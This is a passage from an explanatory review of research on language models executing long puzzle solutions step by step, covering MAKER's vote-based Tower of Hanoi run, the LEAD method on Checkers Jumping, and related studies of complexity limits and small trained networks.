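Voting on longer stretches of moves would be far less efficient. At the same step accuracy, only 37% of 100-move answers would be entirely correct, and practically no million-move answers would be. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call.

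The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a model may repeatedly make the same mistake on the same input. MAKER reduces this risk by discarding any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, then querying the model again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model tried to move disk 2 from underneath disk 1, stated that it had several "only legal" moves, and looped until it reached the token limit.

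The final run used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without separate reasoning, and k = 3. At an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success, and the system made every move correctly. The run needed at least three answers per step, or more than 3.1 million in total. Even if every answer had been only 256 tokens long, the length of the shortest in the first round, they would have totaled about 800 million tokens. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors per step, but Meyerson and colleagues estimated that gpt-4.1-mini would cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models they considered.

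Voting nearly failed at step 10,241, when disk 2 was at the top of the third peg and disk 14 was at the bottom. Many answers moved disk 13 there as if disk 14 were on top. These answers listed the new positions in two different ways, which split their votes between two candidates. The right answer needed 18 rounds to win.

### How much of the algorithm did the program supply?

The two-line procedure in the prompt determines every move, so the model did not have to plan. It had to find the top disks, pick the legal move and write out the new positions. The surrounding program gave the model the previous move, counted the votes and controlled the number of steps. It also rejected any answer whose positions did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, but it did not check whether a move was legal.

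The run is therefore strong evidence of reliable execution but no evidence that the system can discover a procedure, as Meyerson and colleagues note. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that the method requires the boundaries between steps to be defined in advance, and these are often unclear in real work. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had models split multiplication problems into simpler parts themselves, with votes along the way. With enough votes, the system solved every 5-digit by 5-digit problem and 95% of the 6-digit by 6-digit ones.

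The comparison with Shojaee and colleagues' results is also less direct than it seems. Their prompt gave a recursive algorithm, while MAKER's procedure needs only the current positions and the last move. Part of the improvement may come from the easier procedure.

### Steps on which voting makes things worse

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) separated these effects by giving models the same strategy and varying only how they ran it. A model wrote the whole solution at once, wrote any number of steps before restarting from the latest state, or wrote one step per call. One step per call generally worked best, so isolating the steps helps, but GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on larger puzzles.

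For Checkers, their prompt listed the patterns that lead to dead ends and told the model to make any legal move that avoids them. With one step per call and voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11, which take 143 moves. The models Shojaee and colleagues tested had collapsed on puzzles that take 24 moves. The models and set-ups differ, but the gap suggests that the earlier models failed on Checkers largely because they lacked a usable procedure.

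In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any step. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but from n = 12 it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. GPT-5.2 was also wrong more than half the time on some Checkers Jumping steps at n = 15.

Voting makes the more common answer more likely to be chosen, even when it is wrong. If only 40% of answers at a step are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, requiring a lead of 3 votes gives the right answer 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of 10 gives it only 2% of the time, so a single such step ruins nearly every run, however reliable the model is on the other steps.

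On the hard steps, the model usually chose a good move but miscounted when it wrote out the new board. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to omit a checker from a long block of reds, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a long block of blues. Transformers have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols, and Hanoi avoids this because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the cells, which would work like the index hints that helped small transformers add, but they have not tested this.

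Their version of voting also did not discard suspicious answers. They doubt that doing so would catch confident, systematic errors, but it would probably catch these. MAKER's program checked that all 20 disks were present, and a similar check in Checkers Jumping would reject any board with a missing or extra checker. The hard steps would then need more attempts, but miscounted boards could no longer win the vote.

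### Looking ahead from an earlier step

Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy, LEAD, gives the model a little more context on difficult steps. It works as follows:

1. Ask for several independent answers to the current step, usually n of them, and accept the answer if they all agree.
2. If they disagree, have the model write eight steps in a row, once from the current state and once from the state before it.
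3. Discard any sequence that contradicts a step already taken, and replace it with a new one.
4. Count what each remaining sequence proposes for the current step as a vote, and repeat until one answer leads by three.

This helps because a model that often gets a step wrong when it starts there can get it right when it starts a step or two earlier. At n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. When it started one step earlier, its first step was also right 74% of the time, so nearly all the failures seem to have begun with a wrong first step. LEAD discards those sequences. Each round of voting then adds one vote that is almost certainly right and one that is right half the time, so the wrong answer can tie with the right one for a while but almost never gets more votes.

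The table shows the share of Checkers puzzles solved, with a required lead of three votes in both voting methods.

| Model | n | Moves | One step per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
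| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved almost every puzzle requiring 288 moves but none of those requiring 255. The difference depends on whether a puzzle contains a step that the model usually gets wrong, and can't be explained by length alone. LEAD did not always outperform ordinary voting. On Qwen3-235B at n = 14, ordinary voting solved every puzzle, while LEAD solved 84%.

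Using two starting points mattered most. For o4-mini at n = 13, success fell from 76% to 0% when all sequences started from the current state. It fell to 28% when the sequences were just long enough to reach the current step, and to 52% when LEAD kept sequences that contradicted earlier steps.

At n = 13, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with this method, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. GPT-5.2 used 43.5 million at n = 17, or about 135,000 per move. The method uses so many tokens partly because its first check can go wrong. If 90% of answers to a step contain the same mistake, 17 answers will all agree on it about one time in six. Pushkin and Abbé therefore drew 70 answers per step at that size, which would reduce the risk to about one in 1,600.

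The hard steps differed considerably between models. Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining several models, since a step that is hard for one may be easy for another. They did not test this, but it would address the bias that copies of one model share.

### What a correct first step is worth

A correct first step also made later steps in the same sequence more reliable. The effect was strong in GPT-5.2, which usually got all eight steps right if it got the first one right. It was weaker in o4-mini, whose accuracy usually fell as the sequence went on. This effect is the counterpart of self-conditioning on errors, and it may explain why GPT-5.2 did well with restarts, because restarting at an easy position lets the model complete a few correct steps before it reaches a hard one.

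The evidence for a causal effect is weaker than in the running sum, where Sinha and colleagues edited the history. Pushkin and Abbé compared sequences that happened to start correctly with all sequences, pooled across the whole puzzle. Sequences that start correctly are more likely to come from easy parts of the puzzle, where the following steps may be easy as well. Replacing a wrong first step with the right one and then measuring the later steps would show whether the correct start itself improves them. This matters little for LEAD, since discarding sequences with a wrong start improves the votes either way.

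### Newer models and small trained networks

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) again tested single answers, using six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and nine kinds of puzzle, including Hanoi and Checkers. Accuracy was high on small puzzles, then dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the task. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

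Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests brittle rules of thumb. But they also note that on Hanoi, success falls steeply with each added disk even if the accuracy of each step stays constant, so an abrupt drop there fits either explanation. The position of the first error, or the accuracy on single steps, would be more informative.

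Small networks trained on the puzzles fail much earlier. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of T5 (60 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million) to predict the next state of an optimal solution, then fed each model's predictions back to it as input. The best model solved one of nine Hanoi puzzles held back from training, a single-disk puzzle that needed one move. On Checkers, the models solved only puzzles that started in the goal position.

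Mannem and colleagues attribute the Hanoi result partly to errors compounding over exponentially long solutions. That can't be the main reason, because the models failed even with two disks, which takes three moves. A more likely cause is that they never learned the rule. The data contained only 42 Hanoi puzzles with up to seven disks, and some of those were held back for testing. The block-stacking data contained 549 puzzles, and a legal move in that puzzle depends only on the top blocks. T5 solved 97% of new block-stacking puzzles at sizes it was trained on and 81% at larger sizes.
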